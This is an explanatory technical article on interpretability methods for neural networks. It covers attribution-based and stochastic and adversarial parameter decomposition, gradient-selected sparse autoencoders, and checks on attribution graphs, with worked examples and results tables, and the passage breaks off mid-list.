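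Components count as "not needed" only if removing them wholly or partly, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. Braun and colleagues added this condition to rule out decompositions that reveal nothing about the network. For example, 99 vectors could each perform one of the network's tasks by methods the network doesn't use, while a hundredth makes the total come out right. These components would add up correctly, and one would be enough for each task. APD doesn't test these removals and relies on attribution scores instead.

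### One training step

The network's weights are θ, and component c is P_c, which has one number for each weight. A training step on an input x goes as follows.

1. Run the original network and compute the gradient of each of its d outputs with respect to the weights. The score of component c is

 A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σₒ ( Σᵢ ∂fₒ/∂θᵢ × P_c,ᵢ )² ]

 where o runs over the outputs and i over the weights.
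2. Select the k components with the highest scores.
3. Add the selected components together and run the network again with the sum, κ(x), as its weights.
4. Compute three losses and update the components.

The inner sum in the formula is a first-order estimate of how much removing the component would lower output o. It resembles gradient times input, with weights in place of input features. Squaring the estimates and averaging them over all the outputs gives one positive number.

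The losses correspond to the three properties:

total loss = faithfulness + β × minimality + α × simplicity

faithfulness = Σᵢ (θᵢ − Σ_c P_c,ᵢ)²

minimality = distance between the outputs with weights θ and with weights κ(x)

simplicity = Σ |λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ of the selected components, with p at most 1

Faithfulness here means only that the components add up to the weights. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each direction, so pushing the small values to zero lowers its rank.

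Components outside the top k take no part in the second run, so the minimality and simplicity losses don't change them, and only the faithfulness loss does. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the selected components to reproduce the network's hidden activations, partly because they knew the attributions were imperfect.

A version that penalises the scores with a term Σ|A_c(x)|ᵖ, instead of selecting the top k, did worse in early tests. The researchers didn't know why and didn't pursue it.

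### An underestimated component

A small example shows how a scoring error could affect training. Suppose a network has two weights, u = 3 and v = 0.2, and on some input its output is

min(u, 1) + v = 1.2

The first term is saturated. Let component A be (3, 0) and component B be (0, 0.2), which is a correct decomposition. Removing A lowers the output by 1, and removing B lowers it by 0.2. But the gradient is 0 for u and 1 for v, so A scores 0 and B scores 0.2. With k = 1, APD selects B.

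On its own, B produces 0.2 instead of 1.2. If the minimality loss is the squared error, its gradient is −2 for each of B's weights, and one step at a learning rate of 0.1 changes B to (0.2, 0.4), which doubles its score. The components now add up to more than the original weights, so from the next step the faithfulness loss pulls both down. If training continues on this input without the simplicity loss, the components settle at the values in the last column.

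| | Start | After one step | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (2.5, −0.5) |
| Component B | (0, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.7) |
| Score of A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score of B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Drop in output on removing A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Drop in output on removing B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Output of B alone | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Training has moved from a correct decomposition to a wrong one in which both losses are zero. B now does what A did, and B's score stayed above A's throughout. Exact ablation at the end of training also ranks B above A, so a researcher who checked only the finished components would not discover that the first selection was a mistake.

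This feedback is an inference from the algorithm, and the example leaves out other inputs, on which u may not be saturated. APD would then select A and might repair it. Lee Sharkey, one of APD's creators, described the same feedback as useful in episode 41 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025). If two components both respond to one feature, the one that is selected gets the update and scores higher the next time the feature appears, so APD should end up with one component per feature. This helps when the early lead is arbitrary but does harm when a scoring error caused it, and nobody seems to have measured how often the latter happens.

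### What APD recovered

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. The simplest was a toy model of superposition, which is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The network squeezes a few active features through a narrow layer and then rebuilds them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W belongs to one feature and matters only when that feature is present, so the correct decomposition has one component per column. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition can't find it, because they return at most as many parts as the layer has dimensions.

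APD found the columns' directions almost perfectly, but the columns it recovered were 6–11% too short. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced APD's successor, which replaces the attribution scores with learned predictions of how far each part resists ablation. The table compares the two methods. A value of 1 is perfect in every column of the table.

| Toy model | APD: direction | APD: length | Successor: direction | Successor: length |
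|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

A harder test was a toy model of compressed computation, which computes more functions than it has neurons. It has 100 inputs and 50 neurons, and it learns to approximate xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for every input, so each neuron has to help compute several functions. Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components because some "die" during training and are no longer selected for any input. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used mostly the same neurons as the original network did for that function.

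They checked this by removing half of the components at a time. The error stayed fairly low when they kept the components for the active inputs, but rose sharply when the removed half included them. Some components also carried part of a second function, so removing them increased the error when that function was in use. Spreading the neurons over two layers gave similar results, but more components carried parts of two functions.

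So gradient-based selection can find mechanisms that no single neuron or layer contains. It took extensive tuning, though, and these networks are tiny.

### Where APD failed

The two failures in the table arose when Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, into the middle of the superposition model. APD should have found the same set of columns plus one component for the identity matrix, which the network uses on nearly every input, but it didn't.

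APD made a different kind of error in the compressed computation model. It split the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output into 100 parts, roughly one per function. Its successor found 50 rank-one pieces that were nearly always active together, which amounts to a single rank-50 part. Bushnaq and colleagues believe a poorly chosen k caused APD's error.

APD's selection limit was too low for the output matrix to be one shared part. Each of the 100 inputs is nonzero 1% of the time, so a batch of 2,048 examples contains about 2,050 nonzero values, spread over about 1,300 examples. With a shared output matrix, the batch needs one selection for each nonzero value and one for each example that uses the shared part, or about 3,350 in total. APD picks the highest scores across the whole batch, and k was 1.28 per example, which allows only 2,621 selections. Giving each function its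 own slice of the output matrix would need only about 2,050. The simplicity loss may also have favored slices, since an active rank-50 part usually adds more to that loss than an active thin slice does.

The evidence that 50 is the right number is weaker than the evidence for the superposition model, because nobody built a known structure into the output matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were originally unsure what to expect from it. Their own method also split the matrix into about 100 parts when the penalty was too strong. A later post from the project, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, traces that splitting to a mathematical bug.

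### Separating the suspected causes

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest four reasons why the successor is more robust. Each is a possible cause of APD's failures.

| Suspected cause | How it could do harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of k | Too many or too few components take part | Changing k changed the errors in the compressed computation model |
| Updates mostly through the selected components | A component that APD wrongly leaves out has little chance to recover | No separate test |
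| Simplicity loss | It shrinks components, and others have to make up the difference | The successor has no such loss and almost no shrinkage |
| Gradient-based scores | The wrong components learn the network's function | One informal comparison |

Braun and colleagues found that with k = 1.28, APD often had more selections than it needed and divided one function among several components. Lowering k to 1 reduced this, but more components then carried two complete functions. When they restricted every component to rank 1 in each layer of the two-layer model, both problems almost disappeared, even at k = 1.28. If APD kept the same gradient-based scores in that run, bad scores can't have been the main reason for the mixing.

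The shrinkage is harder to explain. Braun and colleagues suspected a conflict between the minimality and simplicity losses. The successor's better results fit that suspicion, but it changed all four things at once, so we can't tell how much each change mattered.

Memory and compute would have limited APD even with perfect attribution scores. Every component is as large as the full set of weights that APD decomposes, so 130 components take 130 times the memory. The attribution formula also needs one backward pass per output, or about 50,000 passes for a language model with 50,000 possible tokens, although Braun and colleagues mention an approximation that might need only one. The later ablation-based method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposed 28 million parameters of a language model.

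To isolate the attribution error, a researcher could train APD repeatedly on the superposition model with the identity matrix, keeping the starting components, k and the losses the same and changing only the rule that ranks the components:

- Rank them by gradient, as APD does.
- Rank them by the exact effect of removing each one alone. With 20 components, this takes 20 extra runs per input.
- Rank them by the average effect of removing them in random groups, which is closer to the strict definition of "not needed".
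- Assign each component to a known mechanism in advance, and select the ones that the input really uses.

If APD fails even when the known mechanisms determine which components are selected, the problem is k or the losses. If it succeeds when exact ablation determines the selection but fails when gradients do, the problem is the gradient-based scores. Recording the rankings at every step would also test the feedback between selection and training, by showing whether components that APD wrongly leaves out early are selected later.

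The closest thing to this experiment is in the comments on *attribution based parameter decomposition*, the post that announced the method. A reader asked how accurate the gradients were, and one of the researchers replied that in earlier versions they had scored components by removing them one at a time and "didn't notice much of a difference".

That is only weak evidence against blaming the gradients. The reply gives no figures, and most of the trials used a network with hand-written weights in which four groups of ten neurons each approximate a different curve. APD was so hard to train on this network that small changes in the settings led to very different results, and Braun and colleagues describe their published example as cherry-picked. Better scores could easily have made no visible difference. The network also has no attention, so trials on it couldn't test the reader's concern about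 saturated softmaxes, which the reader said occur where a network has learned to do something reliably.

However, for the model with 5 features in 2 dimensions, APD worked only after Braun and colleagues took the gradients from the network built out of the components rather than from the original network. Changing the scores alone was therefore enough to make APD work on this model, although the same change didn't help in other models.

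### The Local Interaction Basis

Several of the same researchers had already built an attribution-based method that worked on small networks but gave disappointing results on a language model, which they blamed on something other than the scores. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which looks for a new set of directions to represent a layer's activations. It is meant to discard directions that don't affect later layers and leave as few interactions as possible between the rest. The method has no training loop, so its scores can't cause the feedback described above, but it does use gradients to decide which directions to keep.

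It starts by finding the directions along which a layer's activations vary, and drops those with almost no variation. It then uses gradients collected over the whole dataset to compute how strongly each remaining direction affects the next layer, and drops those with almost no effect. Finally, it draws a graph with edges from directions in one layer to directions in the next, and scores each edge using integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. The edge's strength is the root mean square of these scores over the data, because positive and negative scores could cancel in a simple average.

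The researchers compared this basis with principal component analysis, which considers only how much the activations vary. The new basis needed fewer edges to preserve accuracy on all five small image classifiers they tested, and in one of them about 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough. A single direction in the new basis separated animals from vehicles. Setting that direction to its average value for the correct group raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the researchers had understood its role.

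In the middle layers of five networks that add numbers and compute the remainder after division by 113, the new basis contained a total of 3 irrelevant directions, compared with 14 for principal components. However, its directions weren't consistently easier to interpret. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80–95% of the edges with either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. They found the new directions hard to interpret, apart from a few that track a word's position in the text.

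They suspect that the failure comes from assuming that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which superposition would violate. That is plausible, but their test doesn't rule out inaccurate scores as the cause. They removed the lowest-scoring edges first, and they note that this works only if the scores reflect the edges' importance. If integrated gradients underestimated a few important edges in GPT-2, the graph would look denser than it is. Measuring the importance of a sample of edges exactly would help distinguish the two explanations.

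### Sparse autoencoders that select by gradient

Selection by gradient has worked better in sparse autoencoders. The usual top-k version keeps the k features with the largest activations, so it can neglect a feature that is weakly active but strongly affects the output. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, changed the selection rule to take the effect into account. For a feature with activation z and direction w, they rank by

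z + β × z × |w · ∇L|

where L is the language model's prediction loss and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the activations that the autoencoder rebuilds. The second term is β times an attribution score with zero as the baseline.

They set β to 100,000 to offset the tiny gradients. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 and a slope |w · ∇L| of 0.00001, while a second has an activation of 6 and a slope of 0.00004. The ordinary rule ranks the first feature higher. The new rule scores the first 10 + 10 = 20 and the second 6 + 24 = 30, so it ranks the second higher.

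As in APD, features that aren't selected get no gradient. Even so, selection by gradient left 34% of features dead in GPT-2 small at k = 32, compared with 43% for the ordinary rule. Its rebuilt activations also disturbed GPT-2's predictions slightly less than those from the ordinary rule, including in larger versions of GPT-2. A third kind of autoencoder, which learns to reproduce the model's output instead of its activations, left 29% of features dead in GPT-2 small.

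The largest gain was in steering, where a researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. These features raised the probability of the words they point towards by an average of more than five times as much as ordinary top-k features did, and they raised other words' probabilities less. Three people who rated features without knowing their source found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

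Olmo and colleagues also checked whether training had exploited the score, which might have given some features unnaturally large effects. The strongest features were about as strong as in the ordinary autoencoder, and the average effect rose because fewer features had no effect.

Two differences from APD may explain why errors in the scores did less harm here. The autoencoder's loss is still the error in reconstructing the activations, so a wrongly selected feature doesn't have to learn to produce the network's output by itself. The ranking also includes the activation, so a feature with a gradient near zero can still be selected. When β was so large that the gradient dominated the ranking, both the reconstructed activations and GPT-2's predictions got worse. Olmo and colleagues kept the gradients out of the loss itself because they found that including them tended to make training unstable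 and require a lot of compute.

They tested the first-order estimate before relying on it by disturbing GPT-2's activations in random directions. The size of the disturbance was only weakly correlated with the change in loss. The gradient-based estimate usually predicted the change better, especially for small disturbances and in later layers. But switching a feature off can be a large change, and language models may barely react to small changes around a typical activation yet react strongly to larger ones. In such a flat region, the gradient would rank an important feature too low.

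## Replacing attributions with ablations during training

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in June 2025, has the same goal as APD, but it ablates components during training instead of estimating the effect of ablating them. Bushnaq and colleagues mainly object that systematic errors in attribution scores bias the training updates, which they say can be "catastrophic" for a method that has to find one particular set of vectors.

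SPD also works with smaller pieces. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. A mechanism that spans several ranks or layers appears as several subcomponents that are active together, which researchers have to group afterwards.

### Causal importance

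A subcomponent's causal importance on an input is a number g from 0 to 1 that measures how much of its strength it must keep for the output to stay the same. If g is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, no matter which other subcomponents of importance 0 are removed with it. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay at full strength. If g is 0.3, it can shrink to 30% of its strength but no further.

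Measuring g directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict it. The only input to this network is how strongly the current activations point along the direction that the subcomponent reads. SPD then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

The mask is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between g and 1. Adding up the masked subcomponents gives a new set of weights, W′, and training minimises

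total loss = faithfulness + β₁ × reconstruction + β₂ × layerwise reconstruction + β₃ × minimality

faithfulness = average of (W − sum of the unmasked subcomponents)² over all the weights

reconstruction = distance between the outputs with weights W and with weights W′

minimality = Σ gᵖ over all the subcomponents, with p above 0

The layerwise version masks only one matrix at a time. Without the minimality loss, the prediction networks could set every g to 1, which would prevent all ablation and make reconstruction easy. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one random draw per training step was enough.

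### One masked forward pass

The saturated network from the previous section shows how SPD differs from APD. The network's output is min(u, 1) + v, with u = 3 and v = 0.2. Its two components are A, which holds u, and B, which holds v. The gradient gives A a score of zero. Suppose SPD's prediction networks start with the same mistake.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted importance g | 0 | 1 |
| Random draw r | 0.2 | 0.7 |
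| Mask | 0.2 | 1 |
| Masked weight | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The masked network outputs 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 instead of 1.2, for a squared error of 0.16. The gradient of this error with respect to A's importance is −1.92, so training raises that importance. The gradient is no longer zero because the mask has moved u from the flat part of the function to the sloping part. This happens whenever r is below ⅓, which is about one draw in three.

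If A and B stay fixed, the reconstruction loss stops raising A's importance once it reaches ⅓, because any larger mask keeps u above 1. B's importance should be close to 1, since any reduction in v changes the output. Yet removing A completely lowers the output by 1, while removing B lowers it by only 0.2. Causal importance measures how much of a component the network needs, so ranking components by effect size still requires measuring those effects.

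### Recovering known mechanisms

SPD recovered the known columns of the toy models of superposition almost perfectly. For the model with 5 features in 2 dimensions, five of SPD's 20 subcomponents learned one column each, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. When the model also contained an identity matrix, SPD found two more subcomponents that add up to that matrix.

SPD also decomposed a network with 51 neurons spread over three layers, while APD had difficulty with more than two layers. But SPD's results for multi-layer networks depended on the random seed, and in the two-layer network its subcomponents made the neurons' contributions slightly too large.

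These results don't isolate the benefit of ablation, because SPD changed several other things. For example, a subcomponent with an importance of zero still has a mask above zero on almost every draw, so it keeps learning and can recover from a wrong prediction. The switch to rank-one pieces may also have helped, since the same restriction had nearly eliminated APD's mixing of functions in one model.

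The evidence from the compressed computation model is weaker. In an online discussion of Bushnaq and colleagues' work, a reader objected that SPD had left the model's output matrix whole, and that reading 100 features from a space of 1,000 dimensions was too easy for the input matrix. One of the researchers replied that networks probably do use such output matrices as a single linear map, but agreed that the model was "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped".

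### A lookup table that passes the joint test

A made-up decomposition can pass the simpler test of removing all the unimportant components together and checking that the output stays the same. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which introduced SPD's successor, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), in April 2026, gives an example. Each training input has its own component, which produces the right output on that input and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One last component, with an importance of 0 on every input, makes the components sum to the original weights.

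For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight of 2 and has three training inputs. The made-up components are then 2, 2, 2 and −4.

| Components kept on the first input | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Correct |
| First and second | 4 | Wrong |
| First and last | −2 | Wrong |
| All four | 2 | Correct |

This decomposition passes the joint test on every training input, but it amounts to a lookup table, with a separate component for each input, whereas the real model uses one weight for all of them. The fault appears only when some of the unimportant components are ablated and others are kept.

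Testing combinations also matters when merging explanations. If one set of components explains a first input and another set explains a second, keeping both sets should ideally give the right output on both inputs. With the lookup table, keeping the first and second components gives a weight of 4, which is wrong for both inputs.

The strict definition treats cancellation and redundancy differently. In the earlier model y = A − B, removing both components changes nothing, but both count as important because removing either one alone changes the output. In y = A OR B, at least one component has to be important. The minimality loss is lowest if only one is, and the definition doesn't determine which. A component with an importance of 0 can therefore be a working backup. The other component has an importance of 1 even though removing it alone has no effect, which Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge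 can happen.

### Searching for harmful masks

Random masks would quickly expose the lookup table above, but they can miss rarer combinations. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some input. Half of them add 0.01 each to the output and the other half subtract 0.01 each, so the effects cancel. With random masks, the total effect has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones changes the output by 0.5, which is 17 standard deviations, so random sampling would practically never find this combination.

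With thousands of subcomponents, random masks also practically never remove nearly all the unimportant subcomponents at once, because the average mask value stays close to one half. SPD therefore gets little training in running on the important subcomponents alone.

VPD adds a second optimiser that looks for the most harmful masks:

adversarial reconstruction = maximum over r of the average distance between the outputs with weights W and with weights W′(r)

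This optimiser changes the r values by gradient ascent, keeping them between 0 and 1. In the example, it would raise the masks of the positive subcomponents and lower those of the negative ones. A thorough search at every training step would take too much compute, so VPD carries the r values over from one batch to the next and takes three ascent steps on each. For evaluation, the researchers start a new search on each batch, in case training has left the old one stuck at r values that do little harm.

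The search relies on gradients, so it can get stuck in flat regions and miss harmful masks. But VPD runs the network with any harmful masks it does find and measures the actual change in output. In a control run without the adversarial loss, the decomposed model predicted text worse, especially when the masks of the unimportant subcomponents were close to zero.

VPD also adds a penalty on how often each subcomponent is important. One rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated functions, for instance by responding to one when its input is positive and to the other when it is negative. Splitting it in two doesn't lower the minimality loss, because one half or the other is still important wherever the original was. If a subcomponent is important at s positions in the text, the new penalty is proportional to

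s × log₂(1 + s)

This comes to about 9,970 for one subcomponent that is important at 1,000 positions and about 8,970 for two that are important at 500 positions each, so training now favors splitting the single subcomponent into two.

### A language model with 67 million parameters

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 internal weight matrices, and 9,972 of them were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 of those 9,972 (2.1%) had an importance above zero at any one position in a text.

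The table gives the prediction loss on new text under different masks. The last column shows how much of its original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
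| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The losses look close, but loss falls slowly late in training, so the 205 or so important subcomponents predict text about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. That is still a large part of the model's ability from a small fraction of its subcomponents. According to the researchers, training directly on two of these masks (one using the importance values, the other keeping only subcomponents with importance above 0) would have made their reconstruction almost perfect. But that would have been little evidence that the decomposition was right, as the lookup table shows.

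The adversarial test is harder to pass. The next table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and masked models' predictions after searches of different lengths.

| Search steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps, the search has therefore found masks that make the model much worse than uniform guessing, although they only affect what VPD labelled unimportant. After 20 steps, the masked model's text is not yet complete nonsense.

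Changing the test conditions hurt VPD less than it hurt transcoders, small networks that learn to imitate a model's neuron layers. Some transcoders raised the prediction loss by only 0.18 when each received the original model's activations, as in training. When each received activations already altered by earlier transcoders, the increase was 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's important subcomponents raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every version of the test. The best transcoders therefore outperformed VPD under their training conditions, but much of that advantage came from fitting those conditions.

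### How much robustness to demand

The researchers want VPD to be more robust than this but argue against demanding complete robustness. In a network with superposition, mechanisms that an input doesn't use still add a little interference to the output. These small errors mostly cancel out. An unrestricted adversary could keep all the positive errors and remove the negative ones, so even a decomposition into the true mechanisms would fail the test.

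The example with 100 subcomponents could be a fault or harmless interference. If the same 50 subcomponents add to the output on every input, one set of masks damages every output, and the decomposition has missed something systematic. If the signs change from input to input, masks tuned to one input have little effect on others. The evaluation therefore makes the adversary use the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch. This makes it harder to exploit the interference in one text, but a long search could still exploit quirks of the batch. Applying the masks to new texts would show how much of the 40.2 comes from systematic faults.

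The researchers suggest a practical standard: a decomposition should survive the ablations that people are likely to perform. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter for biology and expect the model to behave normally elsewhere. The masks for that edit are unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated text. This standard is reasonable for a planned edit, which the researcher can also test directly. It is less useful for a general claim about how the model works, because nobody can list in advance all the ablations that such a claim should survive.

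### A prediction in place of a score

Causal importance is also a proxy, because SPD and VPD train networks to predict it for each input instead of measuring it. VPD uses a single transformer that takes in the language model's activations from all layers and positions, including later positions in the text. Based on the dimensions in the paper, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain.

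The prediction differs from a gradient-based score because training keeps testing it against real ablations. These ablations mainly detect predicted importances that are too low, because some allowed mask will then change the output and raise the reconstruction loss. If the predicted importance is too high, the subcomponent stays in place, and only the minimality penalty pushes the prediction down. When that penalty is weak, subcomponents that the model doesn't need can keep a high predicted importance.

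Nobody knows the true mechanisms of the 67-million-parameter model, so the researchers can't check the decomposition against them as they did for toy models. Runs with different random seeds produce only partly similar subcomponents. When the researchers matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The reading and writing directions, compared separately, had similarities of about 0.5. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.61 to 0.81. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case low similarity wouldn't mean that any of them was wrong. But anyone who calls one subcomponent "the" mechanism for a behaviour would then need to check that it reappears in other runs.

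A reader of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised another concern in an online discussion, that VPD favours components that matter at few positions, while the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind deception, might be active at many. One of the researchers replied that VPD had found a pair of subcomponents, used at almost every position, that direct attention to the previous token. The researcher conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all were active at every position.

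### Tests by other researchers

Outside researchers have extended and criticised these methods, but there is little direct replication. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied a modified SPD to a two-layer transformer whose task was to find an earlier copy of a special token and repeat the token after it. The model can solve this only in two steps: it has to mark the token to be repeated as following the special token, then find that token from the final position and copy it. SPD recovered this circuit, using one subcomponent in each of five of the six matrices it decomposed and 11 in the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token.

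Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two of the directions they found made the original model much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on the other examples. This test is stronger evidence than a low reconstruction error because it changes the original model, whereas they partly trained for low reconstruction error by using the importance values as masks.

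They warn that when the data cover only a small part of what a model does, training can write new computation into the unused components. The decomposed model then gets the right answers using a smaller circuit that the original model doesn't have. To make this harder, they masked random subsets of the layers and left the rest of the model intact. VPD's training does something similar.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) report in *Weights Read and Write Features* that VPD did badly on larger models. They decomposed one matrix from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. To test whether the components were recognisable, they gave a language model five text examples, four that activated one component and one that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded only 20% of the time for VPD's components, the same as guessing, and 62% of the time for components from their own method, which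 ties each component to a feature of Gemma's activations. VPD's components also overlapped much more in where they were active (0.44 against 0.03).

Cao and colleagues argue that VPD learns from changes in the final output, which are a weak signal for a matrix with many layers after it. Adding a loss at the matrix's own output improved VPD, which fits this explanation, but VPD still did worse than their method. This seriously challenges the claim that VPD is ready for larger models. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because components can be easy to recognise and still fail when ablated in some combinations. Cao and colleagues left VPD's ablation losses out of their own method after finding mixed or negative effects.

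Some support comes from Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an experiment at Goodfire, the company that developed VPD. In 20 SPD and VPD decompositions of toy models, Mayner grouped subcomponents that tended to be important at the same time. The groups matched the known mechanisms with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On another set of 27 planted decompositions, the same procedure did no better than chance, so causal importance doesn't always carry the information needed for grouping. The correct groups are unknown for the 67-million-parameter model, so Mayner could only compare ways of grouping by their effect on the model's predictions.

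### Training on measured effects

Language models can also learn from interventions on their inputs. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report whether information in the prompt had changed their answer. Suppose a user suggests that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model answers "Sydney". The researchers ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They label the suggestion as influential if the model says "Sydney" at most once, and as not influential if it says so three or four times. If it says so twice, they discard the example.

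They then rewrite only the last line of the model's original response, so that it names the suggestion if the suggestion was influential and reads "none" otherwise, and fine-tune the model on the edited responses. In four open models, this raised balanced accuracy from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on influential and on non-influential information, and guessing gives 0.50. Models trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, so the improvement came from the measured effects and not from learning the format.

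A simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scored 0.76 to 0.89, not far below the trained models. But the rule can't separate matching answers caused by the suggestion from those a model would have given anyway, and the trained models could do so better than chance. One trained model was still wrong on about one in six responses across several kinds of information. Training on user suggestions alone worsened the reports about other kinds of information.

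Zhou and colleagues fix their labels before fine-tuning, so the optimiser can't lower the loss by changing the measurement. In SPD and VPD, the components and their predicted importance both change while the ablations are being run. Fixed labels are practical for Zhou and colleagues because a prompt contains only a few pieces of information, which they remove one at a time. If either of two passages is enough to support the answer, removing one doesn't change it, so this procedure would label both as not influential.

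## Checking an attribution graph before calling it a circuit

A decomposition gives researchers a list of parts, but to explain a behaviour they also have to show how the parts work together. Many do this by drawing an attribution graph for one prompt and one predicted token. The graph is a claim about the model that they can test.

### How researchers build and prune a graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew attribution graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's neuron layers using sparse features that can each write to all later layers. They then replaced the neurons with these features to get a replacement model. For each prompt, they made its output match the original model's exactly by adding the transcoder's errors back as fixed quantities and freezing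 the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values in the original model.

With all this frozen, every feature has a linear effect on the input of every later feature. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w adds up the weights of all the direct paths to t. The edges into a feature sum to its input. The transcoder's errors appear as nodes with no incoming edges. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* draws similar graphs for VPD's subcomponents. It multiplies the activation and causal importance of s by the gradient of t's activation, and blocks any gradient that would flow through other subcomponents.

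A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output, which they read from

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, which removes about nine nodes in ten. The table shows how the graph for one prompt changed at different settings.

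| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from other nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. It's calculated from the graph alone, so 0.70 doesn't mean the 55 nodes would preserve 70% of the model's behaviour. The same caution applies to *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library whose graphs for GPT-2 and a small Llama model reach a completeness of about 0.95.

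Taking absolute values also hides cancellation. If a feature raises the output by 3 along one path and lowers it by 3 along another, both paths count towards its influence, so pruning keeps the feature even though removing it would not change the output.

### What a graph leaves out

An edge measures how strong an influence is on one prompt, but doesn't show what function the target computes. Suppose a subcomponent receives two inputs, both equal to 1. The gradient-based edges are both 1 whether it adds or multiplies them. But if the first input drops to 0, the sum is 1 and the product is 0. A VPD attribution graph alone is not enough to calculate the model's output, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls its explanations incomplete. In a transcoder graph, influences do combine by addition, but only while attention stays frozen.

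Freezing attention can remove the most interesting step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to the tokens after "(B)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information acts through the attention weights. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

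*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a transcoder graph explains the replacement model, and explains the original only if the replacement is faithful. Matching outputs can't establish faithfulness, because two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs in every test. The outputs also often differ. Without prompt-specific corrections, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

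### Four checks

A researcher can test a graph by going back to the original model.

1. Sufficiency: keep the components in the graph, ablate everything else, and see whether the behaviour survives.
2. Necessity: restore the full model, ablate the components in the graph, and see whether the behaviour breaks.
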